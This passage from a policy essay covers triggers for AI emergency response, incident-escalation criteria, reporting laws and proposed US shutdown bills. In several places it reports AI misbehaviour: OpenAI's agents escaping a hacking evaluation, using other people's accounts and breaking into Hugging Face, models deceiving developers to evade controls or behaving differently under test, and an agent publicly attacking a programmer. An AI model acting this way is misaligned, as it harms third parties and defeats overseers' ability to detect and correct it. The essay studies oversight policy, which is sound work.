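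COVID-19 did far more harm than either. Countries negotiated for more than three years before adopting a pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States and without settling the rules for sharing samples of new diseases. The dispute over where the virus came from probably made cooperation harder.

Writers on AI policy draw five conditions from these cases: an institution that rivals trust, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. AI in 2026 meets few of them. But these writers chose cases that were well documented, distinct and already common in debates about AI, and that varied in how much cooperation followed. With about as many conditions as cases, almost any pattern would fit. Like the disaster datasets, the cases also leave out warnings that nobody noticed.

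Clear attribution seems to help governments reach binding agreements, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient. The 2011 Fukushima accident had a clear cause, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was ready to act, but the accident led only to a non-binding plan. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

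Chernobyl is more useful as a case of concealment. Soviet officials did not announce the explosion, but two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected unusual radiation, and Sweden pressed Moscow until it admitted the accident. Radiation crosses borders, and anyone with a detector can measure it. A failing AI system may leave no such evidence outside the company that runs it, unless it attacks somebody, as OpenAI's agents did.

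Treaties also serve a different purpose from emergency powers. The Chernobyl treaties took five months, which is very quick for a treaty, but they were meant to prepare for the next accident. That kind of preparation would come too late if the first serious AI failure were irreversible.

### What each argument depends on

The arguments disagree mostly because they assume different things about concealment and time.

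| Argument | Concealment | Speed and decisive period | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear alarm will come | None needed, because honest experts disagree | Signs stay arguable until very near the end | Most governments accept a sign and act on it in advance |
| Control slips away gradually | None needed | Decades, with no visible end | People keep their economic and political influence after AI does most work |
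| Weaker systems fail visibly first | Systems are bad at hiding, or their failures are independent | Slow enough to learn between failures | Investigators find a serious failure that a system had hidden for a long time |
| Warnings change little | None needed | Too short for slow politics, or rivals will not wait | A warning leads rivals to accept binding limits |
| Threatened leaders act early | Leaders can learn the truth | Long enough to persuade them | Leaders accept that the danger is real and speed up anyway |

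Some of these arguments can be true together. Weaker systems could fail visibly for years, and leaders could fail to act on those warnings, before a stronger system failed without anyone noticing. The first and third arguments conflict most directly, and the 2026 incidents support the third for careless systems. Neither side has much evidence about systems that are trying to hide, where the danger of late recognition would be greatest.

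Nobody knows how long the decisive period for a serious AI failure would last, and officials could not observe it while it was running. The health officer, by contrast, knew when the solvent would reach the wells. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that the decisive period ends without anyone noticing. In the earlier example of weekly signs, officials with strong evidence were more than half sure after 5 weeks, when there would still be a 77% chance that action could help. With weak evidence they needed 26 weeks, by which time that chance would have fallen to 26%, so waiting to be more than half sure would mean acting too late about three times in four.

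## Proposed triggers for an AI emergency

Officials who wait until they are sure an AI system is failing may act too late. One remedy is to decide in advance what sign will trigger action. In the solvent example, the county could have adopted a rule in January: if the tank gauge falls by 2% in a day and nobody can explain it, the plant must telephone the health officer, who must close the wells until a laboratory has tested the water. The officer would then have closed the wells on 2 March, before anyone fell ill and regardless of what had happened to the valve. Engineers, doctors and the plant's owners would still have argued about how much evidence was enough, but in January, when they had time and nobody had anything to hide.

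A rule like this, called a trigger, shortens the recognition lag because people watch for one sign instead of interpreting many. It also shortens the time needed to act because officials have already chosen the measure. It still depends on somebody seeing the sign and reporting it.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. AI companies' safety policies had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and researchers did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. The study recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. People have since proposed triggers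 based on what a model can do, what it has done, or how much danger officials can demonstrate.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

A trigger tied to a test result can come before any incident. Many AI companies have written "frontier safety policies", which list dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will adopt if a model turns out to have them. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, called the general form "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place. Karnofsky argued that people can agree on such a rule without agreeing on whether the danger is close.

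*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Chinese regulators make frontier safety policies compulsory. The policies would fit into China's existing emergency system. A national plan released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Capability thresholds would belong to prevention and monitoring. In one Chinese framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, crossing a "yellow line" calls for more protection, and crossing a "red line" can stop a model's development or release.

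Uncertainty can be enough to activate such a trigger. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. These protections were not very disruptive, though, since they made the model harder to steal and misuse but still allowed Anthropic to release it.

Companies have been less reliable about keeping expensive promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty of them pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty had not published the safety framework they promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The same reasoning underlies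 Tan's race model, in which holding back is pointless if a rival will go ahead anyway. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should write the thresholds into binding rules.

Test results have weaknesses as triggers. Somani and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The test itself can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents got out while the company was measuring how well its models could hack, so a trigger based on the score would have come too late.

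Chinese regulators have already restricted one AI product in response to warnings. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data. Governments can evidently act before a disaster when the measure imposes little burden and applies to their own offices.

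### Testing criteria on ten incidents

The most detailed attempt to write triggers for incidents is by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They reviewed rules from public health, finance, aviation and other fields, considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight. Each incident is classified in one of three ways. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate internationally, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

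An assessor applies the criteria in order. The first two are whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether the incident falls outside the rules, as military uses often do. Under the third, the assessor escalates an incident immediately, even if nobody has been harmed, when an AI system has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone has taken a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or when a developer has lost control. Under the fourth, the assessor checks whether earlier incidents had the same root cause and, if so, treats them as one. The fifth is the level of harm, rated on a scale on which Level 4 is severe and Level 5 catastrophic. The sixth and seventh are whether the harm is spreading across borders and whether it is irreversible. The eighth covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share.

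Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten incidents:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude for espionage | Escalate | AI's role was clear and the attack severe |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Serious when counted together |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Serious when counted together |
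| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for chatbots to learn from | Escalate | The same |
| Researchers got into the exposed database of a platform for AI agents in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Limited harm, but a warning |
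| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to pick targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about a user's violent chats before a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

The first criterion excludes any incident in which AI's role is not established, so it ruled out the ricin plot. The accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that an AI system helped. The plot was therefore never assessed under the third criterion, which is meant to let officials act before harm occurs when AI may have helped with a weapon. The International Health Regulations, by contrast, treat an unknown cause as a reason to report an outbreak.

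Gomez and colleagues dealt better with missing causal evidence for harms that have many cases. Nobody can say whether one troubled user would have become ill without a chatbot, just as no doctor can prove that cigarettes caused one smoker's cancer. But the rate of illness among many users can reveal a link, so the fourth criterion lets assessors judge users as a group. Assessors cannot do this for a single event, such as a first AI-assisted pandemic.

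An AI emergency body needs some such filter because it cannot investigate every crime, but a small change would cover the ricin case. Suspected weapons cases could go to "alert" while investigators ask AI companies to search their records for the suspect's accounts. That would take companies a few hours and would sometimes supply the missing evidence. Gomez and colleagues already allow different levels of confidence about AI's role, so their framework could accommodate this change. They sensibly left out the question of whether anyone intended the harm, because officials can rarely answer it in time.

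The test has limits, some of them acknowledged in the paper. Ten incidents cannot represent every risk, other assessors might have judged them differently, and there were no independent correct answers to check the results against. All ten incidents were already notable, so the test could reveal misses but provided almost no evidence about false alarms. The severity ratings are also less firm than the results suggest. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached Level 4 in any category on the numerical scale. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining categories, so their escalation seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

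The Hugging Face break-in was not among the ten. Hugging Face at first suspected a human attacker, so applying the criteria to what outsiders knew would probably have led only to an alert. In late May, OpenAI staff had seen what was arguably a loss of developer control, which would call for immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues found the same imbalance for most types of incident. The developer sees the hazard first but has the least incentive to report it, and the people who could judge the harm do not know what caused it.

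### What companies already have to report

Reporting laws could correct that imbalance, but Gomez and colleagues think most existing ones require reports too late. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the theft of a model's weights only if death, injury or property damage follows. The EU's AI Act also requires harm for nearly every category of serious incident. Gomez and colleagues found only one provision that applies without confirmed harm, a part of SB 53 about models that deceive their developers to get around controls. On that reading, OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California in late May that its agents had reached the internet.

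By contrast, the International Health Regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, whether or not there is evidence that the patient infected anyone else.

Thresholds can also be too vague or too high. The EU law counts infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a developer cannot easily detect in its own data. SB 53 sets a precise catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but a breach that distressed 10,000 people would fall far below it. European rules for financial firms set several moderate thresholds for measures such as the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the cost. They also require firms to add up incidents that share a cause.

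Continuing harms need another approach. If some chatbot users come to harm every week, a trigger that responds to any harm is always on, and officials will learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues recommend measuring the normal rate and reacting to unusual changes, as banks do with fraud. The choice of baseline matters. If officials reset it every year and respond only to a rise of 20% or more, a harm that grows by 15% a year would never set off the trigger, though it would double in five years. Comparing each year with a fixed starting point would catch it in the second year.

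In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance that defines control incidents and near-misses. Counting these events requires common definitions, since companies may otherwise classify the same event differently. Guidance alone does not require companies to report anything or officials to act on reports.

Reporting deadlines do not help when a company fails to recognize an emergency. Zhang and colleagues note that SB 53 gives companies 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours to report safety incidents. A company that mistakes a loss of control for an ordinary break-in, as OpenAI did in early July, has no reason to think that the law requires a report.

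### What governments would have to show

The bills of late 2026 concern a later step, when officials order a company to stop. Officials need this power partly because the American government has had to improvise. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, describes how the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model over a security vulnerability. The department, apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for advanced AI and gave the company no due process. LawAI takes no firm view on whether the controls were justified, but it wants Congress to pass legislation so that the government no longer has to improvise.

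None of the main proposals is law:

| Proposal | What must be shown | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | Since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | A "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Nothing before release, because the developer needs approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
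| AI Kill Switch Act | That a system could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Department | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | A court | Circulated privately, then leaked |
| California's recommendations | An "emergency" | The state | Advice for legislation in 2027 |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most explicit test. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. "Imminent" means present or impending, so the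 harm need not have happened, but officials have to forecast a disaster of a particular size and kind.

The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order that expires after 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. An order could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so it could have covered the unreleased models at OpenAI.

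Provisional orders suit unclear threats because the Secretary can justify a short halt with much less certainty than a long one. Suppose that halting a popular model costs $10 million a day and the feared harm is $1 billion, the smallest harm that qualifies. A 45-day halt would cost $450 million, so the Secretary should be at least 45% sure that the danger is real. A one-week halt would cost $70 million, so 7% would be enough. Investigators could use the week to find better evidence, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

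The reporting rules in the July version are broader than the power to stop a model. A company would have to report any loss of control and any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' behaviour in late May, if staff had recognised what they saw. An order to stop the model would have been harder to justify, because the agents were using other people's accounts, which is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. Deception by a model would count only outside a designed evaluation, which could exclude much of what OpenAI's agents did during their hacking test.

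The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside checker with access to their records. If the checker decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, about as long as the whole Hugging Face break-in took. The requirement would cover only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, so a smaller developer could have a dangerous model that nobody was required to report.

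The whole Act would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The summary mentions a power to raise that figure but none to lower it. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, more models with those abilities would fall outside the Act.

#### The SAFE and MONITOR Acts

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and make developers liable when their models act against third parties in unintended ways. CAISI, a federal centre, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, described the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for a serious and immediate danger in her office's press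 release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The sponsors released the outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reports. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside companies to identify one.

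Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before a release, which avoids the question of what officials must show at that stage. Under a licensing system, doubt delays the company's release instead of the government's action. Approval before release offers less protection against failures during development, which is when the 2026 failures happened. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These audits might bring warnings to officials sooner than any bill would.

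#### Anthropic's draft

*Politico* published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that critics accused it of letting companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. That criticism would apply equally to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which use similar death counts.

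The more important difference is that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order later. American judges can grant a temporary order within a day, but they want evidence, and the evidence for an unclear threat is likely to be inside the company. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders. Anthropic had recent reason to want that protection, because the export controls targeted its Fable model, but it also has a commercial interest in a high threshold.

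#### The AI Kill Switch Act and California

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's admission in July. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action. The requirement to keep that ability addresses a problem faced by the players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency", who wanted to shut machines down but did not know how.

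California's advisers recommended a similar pairing of measures on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

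The federal bills have less time. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, belongs to the 119th Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led the original version but has not formally joined the revised one. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

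#### Permission to act and instructions to act

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement rather than measurement. The post predates the Act's draft text, but its objection applies to most of these proposals. They set out when officials may act, whereas a trigger in the strict sense also requires a response. In the FRONTIER summary, only the duties to report and refer work that way.

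The same post suggests concrete signs that companies could adopt for themselves, such as a model acting outside its test environment. That sign would have appeared at OpenAI in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and no one would have needed to decide whether 50 lives were at risk. However, the post was written in November, when hindsight made the right sign much easier to think of than it was in May.

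### Objections

#### False alarms

A sign that is common enough to catch real failures will usually appear in harmless cases too. Suppose a company's monitors flag unexplained network traffic in ten harmless tests a week and one real escape a year, which is 520 false alarms for each real one. If pausing and checking a test costs $20,000, the false alarms cost about $10 million a year, which is worthwhile if an escape would do more damage than that. If each alarm instead shut down a product at a cost of $1 million, the false alarms would cost $520 million a year.

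The false alarms are therefore a stronger argument against tying a drastic response to a weak sign than against having triggers at all. A weak sign could automatically pause one test, and a second, independent sign could bring in the government. Similarly, a country must notify WHO of a single case of smallpox, but that case does not close any borders.

False alarms cost money, and people who see hundreds of them may start to dismiss them, as participants in the blood-cell experiments became stricter about calling a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare. An automatic pause helps because nobody has to be convinced each time, but staff under pressure to meet a release date will want to switch it off.

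#### Emergencies that become routine

Critics of emergency powers can point to the dozens of American national emergencies that presidents renew every year. A president could also use a power over AI models against a company that had displeased the White House.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must make a fresh finding for each renewal, state the conditions for ending the order and bear the burden of proof at the hearing. These protections partly provide the review of the facts that the Cato Institute's 2025 commentary called for. The orders would also fall on wealthy American companies, which can afford to sue, whereas most long-lived emergencies involve sanctions against foreigners. Both are good reasons to expect less abuse, but they also mean that officials will expect a lawsuit over every order. The Canadian case suggests that this makes careful officials hesitate when the evidence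 is weak.

#### Companies that avoid the sign

Once a threshold is written down, companies might avoid triggering it by training a model just under the computing limit, classifying an escape as part of a test, or not looking for the warning sign at all. The July FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting rules. Suppose a company expects that reporting an incident would delay a product at a cost of $50 million, and that hiding it for 60 days would risk a $60 million fine. Based on cost alone, it would report only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 83%.

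Higher fines and a better chance of detection would encourage reporting. The embedded evaluators in the SAFE AI Act and the whistleblower protections that Somani and colleagues recommend are meant to improve detection. By contrast, international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, so that pilots and airlines have less to fear from reporting them. The EU's code of practice for AI partly follows this approach by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

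The two approaches can conflict. Bureau of AI reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. A penalty for hiding near misses encourages companies to look for them, but companies have a reason not to look if they can be penalized for having one. Near misses are the evidence officials most need before the first serious failure.

#### Officials who ignore the trigger

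Even a clear sign may not lead the people who receive it to act. The FAA kept the 737 MAX flying despite its own December 2018 estimate. Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause when keeping it looked disadvantageous. The federal bills would mostly give the decision to a member of President Trump's cabinet, who may share the president's scepticism about the danger.

A legal duty to respond would make a trigger harder to ignore. Congress could, for example, require the Secretary either to issue a provisional order within a day of a checker's referral or to publish the reasons for refusing. The Secretary would keep the final say, but a decision not to act would be dated and recorded under the Secretary's name. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts goes further by making a pause the default. Applying that rule to all of a company's products would be far more disruptive than applying it to a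 single test, and no government has proposed it.
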